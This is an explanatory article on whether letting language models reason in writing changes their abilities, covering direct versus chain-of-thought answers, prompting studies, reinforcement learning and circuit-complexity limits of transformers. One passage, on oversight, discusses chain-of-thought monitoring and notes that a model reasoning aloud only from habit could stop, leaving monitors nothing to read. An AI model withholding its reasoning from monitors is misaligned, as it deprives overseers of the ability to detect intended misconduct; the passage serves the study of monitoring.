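# Does letting a language model reason in writing change what it is able to do?

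## Answering at once, answering after writing, and three ways to read a failure

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to extend a user's question into a reply, a small piece at a time. In the early 2020s, researchers found that a model often fails a question when it must answer immediately but solves the same question when it can write out some working first. This working, called a chain of thought, is text that the model writes before its final answer and can read while producing the rest.

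Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, on 907 mostly easy problems from school mathematics competitions. It solved 45% of them when it had to answer at once and 90.6% when it could reason in writing. The model was the same in both runs, so it is not obvious what the lower score measures. The model may be unable to solve the other problems without writing, it may have the ability but not use it unless asked for the steps, or a test that demands an instant answer may prevent it from showing the ability.

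### What happens between question and answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The network then takes the whole sequence so far and predicts the next token. It does this with a stack of layers: each layer takes the numbers that the layer below produced, mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and sends the result upward. The designers choose the number of layers before training, and a hard question goes through exactly as many as an easy one. One run through the stack is a single pass, and it yields one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. (Anthropic's documentation uses "single pass" more loosely, for a whole reply without scratch work.)

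According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a longer question makes a model's computation wider, but the computation gets deeper only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input.

A model that answers 37 × 24 at once has to produce 888 in a single pass, assuming for simplicity that 888 is one token. By the top layer, it must have computed something equivalent to 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148 and added the two, or found 888 another way, such as by recalling the product from its training text. If it computes 740 and 148 only in the last layer, no layer remains to add them, and the network cannot send them back to an earlier layer within that pass.

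The problem is easier for a model that can write "37 × 20 = 740", then "37 × 4 = 148", then the sum. The model runs through its full stack of layers for each token. Once 740 is in the text, every later pass receives it at the bottom layer, just as it receives the question, so the last step is a single addition. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the written text to working memory because, in the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, the text is the only route by which information from later layers gets back to earlier ones.

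Writing therefore gives the model more passes and also stores intermediate results where later passes can use them from the start. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that intermediate tokens extend what a transformer can compute, by an amount that depends on how many it writes. Their theorem concerns problems whose size grows without bound, so it does not rule out an instant answer to a problem as small as 37 × 24.

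A model can do more than one step of arithmetic in a single pass. Greenblatt also tested Opus 4.5 on random expressions that combine five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. Answering at once, it got about 46% right. Lucky guesses can't explain that score, since the answer might be almost any whole number. The model must have combined several steps inside the network without writing any of them down, which is called latent reasoning. Models can therefore do some latent reasoning, but whether they can do enough for a particular task remains an open question.

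### Ways of getting an answer

The oldest way to obtain a chain of thought is to ask for one, for example by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Newer models have a built-in thinking mode, in which the model writes reasoning before its reply. Developers train models to do this by giving them practice problems and rewarding reasoning that leads to correct answers. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, describes a model that restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the approaches that fail. Users never see much of this text, which can run to thousands of tokens even before a one-word reply. Anthropic returns a summary or nothing, and OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens but charges for them.

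Getting a model to answer without reasoning can be hard. Switching thinking mode off and asking for the answer alone gives a requested direct answer, but the model may still write out its working in the ordinary reply. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Thinking Inertia*. They asked Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with published weights, for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. With thinking mode off and an instruction to answer "directly without any reasoning", the model still named the width x, applied Pythagoras' theorem, solved for x and multiplied to get the correct area of 50.

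A tester can take that choice away by writing the opening of the reply and capping its length, which gives a forced direct answer. When Lei and colleagues began the reply with "The answer is" and an open box for the result, Qwen3-32B immediately filled in the correct answer, 50. The model therefore did not need the working it had written earlier for this question, unless it remembered the question from training, which one example cannot rule out. That success is not typical, since across four models, accuracy on mathematics questions with no answer options fell from 84% when thinking was only switched off to 33% when the tester began the reply.

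A failure on a forced answer can also be hard to interpret. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) collected all three kinds of answer from the same models: answers with chain of thought, requested answers, and forced answers, which were limited to 16 tokens after the opening of the box. In one question, a boy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what to multiply 10 by instead, which is 3/2. Another Qwen model reached this answer in 218 tokens when asked to reason and in 84 when asked not to, again by writing out its working. When forced to answer, it filled the box with "10 × 3/2", which the scorer marked wrong even though it contains the correct reciprocal. The model seems to have converted the division correctly but reported the whole multiplication instead of just the number to multiply by.

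The method used to get direct answers can change the measured benefit of reasoning several times over. On a set of competition problems, Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested on mathematics, gained 2.7 percentage points from chain of thought compared with requested direct answers, and 16.0 points compared with forced ones. Most of the difference came from the requested answers, 79% of which ran past 16 tokens, so the 2.7-point gain largely compares reasoning with reasoning. The 16.0-point gain is closer to the effect of writing, though beginning a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb the answer in other ways. Ariel and colleagues do not treat either comparison as right for every purpose.

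Another test is to put filler tokens before the answer, meaning text unrelated to the problem, such as a count from 1 to 300. The network then has more tokens to process but no written partial results to use, which separates these two effects of writing. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without. Counting to 300 did raise Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%, but the model reached 90.6% with written reasoning, which suggests that most of the benefit on these problems comes from what the text contains.

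Outside testers are losing some of these options with the strongest current models. OpenAI does not let them set reasoning effort to none on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic does not let them turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, and Google Cloud's documentation says the same of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. On Claude 4.6 and all later models, Anthropic has also stopped letting testers write the start of the model's reply, so they can no longer use that method to force a direct answer. Evidence about what a model can do without writing out its reasoning comes disproportionately from older models and from those with published weights.

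### Three readings of a failure

On the inability reading, the model fails the task because it cannot do it. If the same model has solved the task in writing, this claim must be narrowed to "it cannot do the task without writing", unless one holds that a success reached through writing does not count as the model's own, which is a dispute about what ability is. The narrower claim is better supported if the model still fails when the wording and answer format change, and if it fails more often as the task requires more steps that depend on one another. Correct answers to new problems of the same kind, when the model has to answer at once, are evidence against it.

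Sometimes a model simply lacks the knowledge to answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares forced answers with reasoned ones on questions about future events. The two matched on 67% of questions, and reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on questions like those in the model's training. When a forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the model's candidate answers, which the researchers call genuine ignorance. That seems right, since a model that lacks a fact will often still lack it after a page of reasoning. Failing 37 × 24 is different because the question contains everything needed to work out the answer.

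On the default reading, the model can do the task but answers without the steps it needs unless something prompts it to take them. A natural test is to add an instruction that carries no information about the problem, such as "think step by step". If that turns failure into success, the model could already produce the steps. If the model had already reasoned at length and still got the answer wrong, the default reading is a poor explanation. There is some evidence that the default varies with difficulty. Among the models with published weights that Ariel and colleagues tested, harder mathematics questions were more likely to get a long answer despite the request for a bare one. The effect was modest, an 11% rise in the odds for every ten points of difficulty.

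The default and inability readings can both be true of the same model. It may be unable to multiply two long numbers in a single pass and also be in the habit of answering without writing out the steps. The nudge reveals the habit but doesn't show what the model can do in a single pass. The habit can explain a failure only when the model was free to write, so it cannot explain one when the model was forced to answer directly.

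The set-up reading is that the prompt, the answer format or the token limit kept the model from showing what it can do. If changing the format alone, with no added room for reasoning, restores the right answers, that supports this reading. Persistent errors in clear, complete and correctly formatted replies are evidence against it. Testers can easily set the token limit too low. On OpenAI's reasoning models, the limit on a reply's length includes the hidden reasoning, so a model can run out of tokens before any visible answer appears. OpenAI advises allowing at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. If a tester allows 300 and marks the blank replies as wrong, those marks reflect the token limit rather than the model's ability.

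*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test in which Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, labelled short texts as positive or negative. It scored 79% with step-by-step reasoning and 3% without. The researchers tried three versions of the request for a one-word answer, found no improvement, and concluded that the model cannot produce correct answers without reasoning. A score of 3% is hard to square with that conclusion. With two labels in roughly equal numbers, a model that guessed at random would be right about half the time, and so would one that always replied "positive". To score 3%, a model must either pick the wrong label almost every time, which requires telling the texts apart just as well as picking the right one does, or fail to return anything the scorer recognises. The second seems much likelier. Reading the raw replies would show whether that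 happened, which rewording the request does not.

Choosing the wrong reading can lead people to underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A regulator who tested Opus 4.5 with forced direct answers and took the failures for inability would record a score of 45% for a model that solves twice as many of the same problems in ordinary use. A developer who assumed the model could solve all of those problems without writing out its reasoning would overestimate it.

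That second error matters for oversight. Korbak and colleagues propose that developers monitor models' chains of thought for signs of intended misconduct, and they distinguish a model's *necessity* to think out loud from its *propensity* to do so. If a harmful plan is too complicated to work out without writing, the model has to put some of its reasoning into text that a monitor can inspect, though the monitor may not understand it. A model that writes only out of habit could stop, leaving the monitor nothing to read. This distinction closely parallels the one between the inability and default readings. Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that existing evaluations of written reasoning did not separate necessity from propensity.

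## Arithmetic word problems: the prompts that turned failure into success

In 2021, large language models could write short computer programs but often could not work out what those programs would output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to the fixed number of layers in a single pass. They kept the same architecture but let the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before it answered.

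In the first test, researchers trained models of different sizes on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Some models were trained on only the problems and answers, while others were also given the working that children learn at school (for 29 + 57, 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 carried, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8). On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without working failed completely. Among the models with working, accuracy rose with size. Writing out the steps clearly helped the models carry out the procedure, but they may not have learned that procedure before this training.

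Nye and colleagues also tested a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), giving it a few solved examples in the prompt and no extra training. It evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly when it answered at once and 20.1% when it first wrote out the value of each term. On small artificial Python programs, tracing the program line by line raised its score from 11% to 26.5%, but only after the researchers changed the scoring rule. The original rule required the result to be named "output", but the model kept calling it v0, the variable's name in the program. Under that rule it would have scored about zero because of the naming mismatch, which could have been mistaken for an inability to reason.

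### Worked examples in the prompt

A month later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported much larger gains on ordinary word problems, again without extra training. The prompt contained eight solved problems followed by a new one. In one version each example gave only the answer, and in the other it gave the reasoning and then the answer. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems that take several steps, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 17.9% when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included reasoning. On MultiArith, an older set of multi-step problems, its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

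The same examples did not help small models. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 4.9% on GSM8K without reasoning and 4.1% with it, and Wei and colleagues found that small models in general wrote fluent but illogical working. These models had room to write and a demonstration of the method but still failed, so inability explains their failures well. Reasoning also made no difference on problems that needed only one operation, of which the largest PaLM solved 94.1% either way.

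### "Let's think step by step"

A model given worked examples in its prompt might pick up the method from them. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a numerical answer. Their main model, which Wei and colleagues had also tested, was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.

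| Study | What brought out the reasoning | Model | GSM8K, before and after | MultiArith, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Eight worked examples | PaLM 540B | 17.9% → 56.9% | 42.2% → 94.7% |
| Wei and colleagues | Eight worked examples | text-davinci-002 | 15.6% → 46.9% | 33.8% → 91.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | One added sentence | PaLM 540B | 12.5% → 43.0% | 25.5% → 66.1% |
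| Kojima and colleagues | One added sentence | text-davinci-002 | 10.4% → 40.7% | 17.7% → 78.7% |

The added sentence is the same for every problem and contains no number, fact or method relevant to any of them, so the model seems to have had the skill already. Kojima and colleagues concluded that language models have "untapped" abilities that simple prompts can draw out. This is the default interpretation, and most later arguments for it start from their result.

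The wording of the added prompt matters. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen on MultiArith, where the model scored 17.7% without one. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5% and "It's a beautiful day" 13.1%, so merely disturbing the usual format did not help. "Let's think" reached 57.5%, and "First," reached 77.3%, almost as much as "Let's think step by step." "First," is a natural way to open a worked solution, so a model that continues text will tend to write the rest of one, even though the word is hardly an instruction to reason.

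The replies without reasoning began with "The answer is" or a similar phrase, so the testers had pushed the model towards answering at once. The choice of phrase could also determine whether reasoning appeared to help. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, reasoning raised the model's score from 12.7% to 54.8% when the phrase was tailored to the answer format, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% when the phrase was a plain "The answer is". A score of 12.7% on yes-or-no questions suggests replies that the scorer could not parse, much like the 3% that Kimi-K2.5 scored on its labelling task. On MultiArith, reasoning still helped with the plain phrase, raising the score from 22.7% to 79.3%.

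### What the written steps do

The default reading explains why a nudge works, but not why the model has to write anything. The nudge might activate knowledge that the model could then use without the text. Or the written steps might do part of the computing, as "740" and "148" do when a model multiplies 37 by 24. To help separate these views, Wei and colleagues ran three controls on LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with answer-only examples and 14.3% with examples that included reasoning.

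In one control, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. In one problem, Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. With full reasoning, LaMDA calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second period and added the first 4 points to get 9, the correct answer. With an equation alone, it wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6", taking a quarter of the 20 minutes instead of a quarter of the 4 points. It also miscalculated. The expression equals 9, so correct arithmetic would have given the right answer by coincidence. Equations alone left the GSM8K score at 5.4%. On ASDiv, a simpler set of word problems, they gave 45.9%, close to the 46.6% with full reasoning and well above the 40.1% with no reasoning. An equation seems to be enough when the wording translates easily into one, while on GSM8K the model needed sentences to work out what to calculate.

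Another control replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. LaMDA scored 6.4%, so extra tokens alone did not help. But nobody had trained LaMDA to compute over dots, and some later models gain a little from filler tokens.

The most informative control put the reasoning after the answer. The prompt contained the same worked examples in the other order, so it gave the model as much instruction in the method and as much of a reminder of what it knew. The score was 6.1%. The effect is larger on a task where the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after two people each flip it or leave it alone. LaMDA scored 49.0% without reasoning, 99.6% with reasoning first and 50.2% with reasoning last, which is no better than guessing. The reasoning helped because the model could read the steps when it produced the answer.

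Both views are right about these models. The models could write out the steps but often didn't unless prompted, and without the steps they usually couldn't get the answer.

That limit came more from the models of 2022 than from the problems. When Ariel and colleagues forced Qwen4-Max to answer 100 GSM8K questions directly in 2026, it scored within 6.1 percentage points of its chain-of-thought result. PaLM's gap had been 39 points. Some of the difference may be due to memorization, since the questions have been public since 2021.

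### Which tasks gain

Also in 2022, Suzgun and colleagues gathered tasks that language models were still failing into a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they started with over 200 tasks and dropped those on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, along with others that were too small or awkward to score. Some of the remaining 23 tasks are about language, such as working out dates from a description, and others are closer to running an algorithm, such as evaluating a logical expression. GPT-3 and PaLM scored below the average human rater when asked directly. Since Suzgun and colleagues chose the tasks partly for these failures, reasoning has more room to help on this benchmark than on a random set of tasks.

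A model can also answer some BIG-Bench Hard tasks correctly without doing the reasoning they are meant to test. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, describes a task in which the model must name the shape that a set of drawing commands produces. Whenever there are three line commands, the answer is "triangle", so a model could learn that rule and answer immediately without tracing the shape. The old tasks also need few steps of reasoning, because their designers made them to challenge weaker models. Even so, Ariel and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen4-Max's score on BIG-Bench Hard by 16.2 points over its forced direct answers, more than twice its gain on GSM8K.

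In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to find out which kinds of task benefit from chain of thought. It added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. BIG-Bench Hard gained the most of the datasets outside those three groups, but it consists largely of algorithmic, arithmetic and logical problems.

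They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, up to 95% of the gain came from questions that had an equals sign in the question or the model's output. Some of the small gains elsewhere may be underestimates, since in 16 of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. But that problem probably affected questions with equals signs too.

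Sprague and colleagues also split problem solving into making a plan and carrying it out. For GSM8K, they had models write a Python program to solve each problem. Then either a model stated the program's result at once, a model worked through the program step by step in writing, or a computer ran it. For many models and datasets, having the plan accounted for only a small part of the gain over direct answers. Working through the plan in writing added much more, and running it on a computer usually did better still. We would expect this pattern if written steps do part of the computing. On the ping-pong problem, by contrast, LaMDA's plan itself was wrong. The difference may be that the models of 2024 were better at making plans.

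### Reasoning that the most likely reply hides

One could object that adding "Let's think step by step" tells the model what to do. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) found a way to look for reasoning without asking for it. They worked mainly with base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions or solve problems.

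At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software often picks the most probable one. Wang and Zhou changed only how the first token of the reply was chosen. They started a reply from each of the ten most probable first tokens and let the model continue in the usual way. This produced ten replies to the same question, without any instruction to reason.

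In one GSM8K question, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price, and the task is to find the cost of 16 glasses. The most likely reply from PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, was the wrong answer "$60.00", and several of the other replies also gave 60. The reply generated from the tenth candidate began "We can calculate the price". It worked out the full price, 16 × 5 = 80, subtracted 40% of the price of eight glasses, which is 16, and reached the correct answer of $64.

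Nobody using a model in practice knows the answer in advance, so Wang and Zhou needed a way to choose among the ten replies. They used the model's confidence in the final answer. For each token of that answer, they subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, and took the average:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities for each token. Δ is near 1 when the model strongly favours one answer and near 0 when another is almost as likely. It was 0.029 for "$60.00" and 0.994 for "$64". For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the reply with the highest Δ among the ten contained a chain of thought.

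Choosing replies this way raised PaLM 2's GSM8K score from 34.8% to 63.2%. Little of that gain came from having ten tries instead of one, because taking the most common answer among ten ordinary random samples gave only 40.6%. Those samples mostly started with an answer, so they almost never included reasoning.

This finding strengthens the default reading considerably. Writing the steps was already among the model's likely replies, but an immediate answer was more likely. Wang and Zhou suggest that the model tends to answer immediately because most questions in its training text are easy enough to answer that way. Their method still works by getting the model to write out the steps, so it gives no more evidence than Kojima's did of what a single pass can do.

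It also stops working quite quickly as problems get longer. It raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two coin flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. The model wrote out the flips and lost track of the coin. Wang and Zhou found correct reasoning when a problem took one or two steps, but it was hard to find at three or more. They concluded that on several BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the usual worked examples taught the model a procedure it seldom produced by itself, such as noting after each statement who is telling the truth. Whether a prompt reveals an ability or supplies part of it therefore varies from task to task.

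### What later training adds

The same question arises earlier, in training. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind thinking modes, could give the model new steps or get it to use steps the base model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the strong claim that all the trained model's reasoning paths are already in the base model. The main evidence, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes it, is that trained models do better when each model gets only a few tries, but base models often catch up when they get many.

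*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 GSM8K problems that a base model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong with its most likely reply but got right after training. When its replies were sampled at random, the base model solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved every one within 64 attempts. This is a generous standard of ability, because someone has to know the answer to pick out the correct attempt, and a model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning, as nearly happened with the ping-pong equation.

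Other results avoid that objection by scoring a single reply. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) changes how text is sampled from a base model and matches reinforcement learning on tests that include mathematics and programming. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) is even closer to Wang and Zhou's work. It finds that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's reply can bring the model near the level of its trained counterpart. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning helps by changing the model's choice at a few points where it is uncertain, mostly promoting tokens that the base model already favoured.

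The prompt still affects how capable a base model appears. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked examples generally raised the model's scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On harder problems, examples could keep its reasoning too short, so the developers removed them and let the model determine how much to write.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the reasoning steps from the decision to use them. They sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds by the activity inside the network. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that made it write that kind of sentence. The base model then solved problems while the trained model ran alongside it. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the trained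 model's activity determined which adjustment to apply. Across four pairs of models, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the version trained with reinforcement learning, while adjusting only around 5% to 12% of the tokens. Random adjustments of the same size made the base model worse.

The average covers both easy and hard problems, and the adjustments closed more of the gap to the trained model on the easy ones. For the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, the adjusted base model scored 95.5% on GSM8K, up from 69.5% before adjustment and close to the trained model's 97.2%. On the harder MATH-500, it scored 81.8%, up from 61.1% but well below the trained model's 95.8%. The researchers also fitted the adjustments to the trained model's next tokens, so the adjustments may have carried over some of what that model learned in training. Still, a handful of adjustments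 could hardly contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, and most of the improvement on GSM8K seems to come from better use of steps the base model could already write.

Other kinds of training seem to add more. When a model had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, the same method closed only 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues think imitation teaches steps the base model lacks, though they allow that their method may have failed to find the right adjustments. Reinforcement learning may also teach some missing steps if it goes on long enough. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the benefit of short training to abilities the model already had, but finds modest real improvements in reasoning after longer training.

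## Composing permutations: what theory says a single pass cannot compute

Newer models can immediately answer many word problems that PaLM could solve only by reasoning in writing, so the limit on what models can do without written reasoning changes as they improve. Theorists have asked whether part of that limit would remain however good the training was. They study a network's expressive power, meaning the set of functions it could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. Much of their work concerns the problem of determining where each of five objects ends up after a long list of shuffles.

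Put five objects, A to E, in a row. Write a shuffle as five numbers, each giving the place that the new occupant comes from. The shuffle 2 3 1 4 5 puts the object from place 2 first, the one from place 3 second and the one from place 1 third, and leaves the last two alone. Four shuffles in a row then work out like this:

| Shuffle | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
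| 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 4 2 1 3 5 | E C B D A |
| 2 1 3 5 4 | C E B A D |

Each arrangement follows from the one above it and a single shuffle. Five objects have 120 arrangements and 120 possible shuffles, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every possible step. A model that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle does one lookup at a time, and the thousandth is as easy as the first. If it answers immediately instead, it has to compute the final arrangement, C E B A D, from the whole list of shuffles within a fixed number of layers.

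A network can't track a series of shuffles just by counting them, because their order matters. Doing 1 2 4 5 3 before 2 3 1 4 5 gives B D A E C, where the table has B C D E A. In the coin-flip task that LaMDA and PaLM 2 attempted, only the number of flips matters, so a network could ignore their order.

### A single pass as a shallow circuit

Theorists make "too many steps for one pass" precise by comparing the network to a Boolean circuit, a set of simple gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes in zeros and ones and outputs a zero or a one. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive, depth measures how long the circuit takes. A wide, shallow circuit can do many operations at once but few in sequence. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so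 theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. In NC¹, no gate takes more than two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. In all three classes, the number of gates must stay polynomial in n, meaning below some fixed power such as n² or n⁵. P contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, but nobody has proved that NC¹, or even P, is larger than TC⁰.

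Where a transformer falls depends partly on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number it stores. With unlimited precision, a single number could hold the entire input, which no real hardware allows. Most theorems assume logarithmic precision, meaning the number of bits is proportional to log n for an input of n tokens. Ten bits are enough to number 1,024 positions and twenty are enough for a million, so a network with this precision can represent a token's position or the number of tokens of some kind it has read.

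With that assumption, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps solves only problems in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the usual proof, which replaces each operation in the network with a small circuit and connects these circuits. In each layer, the attention mechanism scores a position against the positions it can read, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of what those positions hold. No score depends on another in the same layer, so a circuit can compute them all in parallel, with one copy of the same small circuit for each pair of positions. Averaging requires adding up n numbers. Majority gates can do this at fixed depth because they can test whether at least a given number of inputs are 1, which lets them count. The number of gate levels per layer therefore doesn't grow with the length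 of the input, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth, which keeps it in TC⁰.

### Why five objects

Adding a list of numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7 is also a task with a running state, yet it lies inside TC⁰ because a circuit can count first and take the remainder at the end. Mathematicians can break the composition of shuffles of up to four objects into a few rounds of similar counting. They cannot do this for five objects, because of the same fact about permutations that explains why there is no general formula for solving fifth-degree equations.

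David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. His proof turns a circuit of logic gates into a list of shuffles. "False" means leaving the objects alone, and "true" means some shuffle that moves all five objects in one cycle. To compute "x and y", the proof uses two such cycles, a and b, and puts four entries into the list: a if x is true, b if y is true, the reverse of a if x is true, and the reverse of b if y is true. If x is false, only b and its reverse can remain, and they cancel. If y is false, a and its reverse cancel in the same way. If both are true, the four entries need not cancel, because order matters, and with five objects a and b can be chosen so that the result is another cycle of all five, which can serve as "true" in the next gate. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times longer, so a circuit whose depth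 is proportional to log n becomes a list of polynomial length.

A fixed-depth circuit that could compose such lists could therefore evaluate every circuit in NC¹, which would make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. Theorists widely believe that the two differ. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can do the five-object task for every list length in a single pass, but one that writes about n intermediate tokens can.

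Their theorem does not rule out a network that fails on a few awkward lists and gets nearly all the others right. He and colleagues therefore studied the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on randomly drawn inputs, which they call the ceiling of a task. They used only the 60 shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps, because with all 120 a network could easily rule out half of the answers by counting whether the number of swaps is odd or even. On the 60, the ceiling for long lists is the rate of blind guessing, 1 in 60, again assuming that the circuit classes differ. Part of the reason is that random lists are about as hard as the worst ones, since anyone can disguise a particular list as a random one by inserting a random shuffle and its reverse between each pair of neighbours.

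### What each number of written steps adds

Writing changes the picture by an amount that depends on how much the model writes. For an input of length n, and with logarithmic precision, the main results are these:

| Written steps | What some transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every regular language, including the five-object task |
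| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic number of steps means about ten written tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer writing a chain this short can solve only problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory, and they knew of no concrete problem that the chain helped with. Li and colleagues then showed that, when numbers are stored without an exponent, such a chain adds nothing beyond TC⁰. If each written token is one of two symbols, ten tokens allow only 1,024 chains, and a circuit can check them all at the same time and keep the one that the network would have written. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but the number is still polynomial. A chain as long as the input has exponentially many possible versions, so this method no longer works.

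A transformer that writes about n steps can recognise every regular language, meaning any language that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton reads its input once from left to right and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The five-object task needs an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each written token records the current state. To write the next one, the network reads the last state it wrote, uses attention to fetch the next input symbol, and looks up the new state. The arrangement column above lists these states for the four shuffles.

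More generally, let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps, and TIME(t) the set that a Turing machine can solve in t steps. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a simple device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

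A transformer that writes t tokens can thus carry out at least t steps of ordinary computation, and at most about t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. If t can be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. One such problem is whether one can get from one point to another along one-way streets. Under standard assumptions, fixed-depth transformers cannot solve it in general without writing, but about n² written steps are enough to carry out an ordinary search. Merrill and Sabharwal note that so many passes through a large model would often be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million.

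The bottom row of the table needs a model that stops when it produces a special token, since nobody can fix the length of the computation in advance.

These results show how many steps are enough for a whole class of problems, but a particular problem might need fewer. Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds on the number of written steps that various standard algorithmic problems require. Their bounds apply to hard attention, in which the network uses only the positions with the highest score. Real models spread attention over many positions, which tends to be more powerful, so they might need fewer steps than these bounds imply.

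### How written tokens replace a memory

The results in the lower half of the table depend on showing that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. Such a machine has a tape of cells, a head that is over one cell at a time, and a fixed list of rules. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, writes a new one, moves at most one cell left or right, and enters a new state. A transformer has no tape and cannot change a token once it has written it, so Merrill and Sabharwal have it keep a log. It writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction moved.

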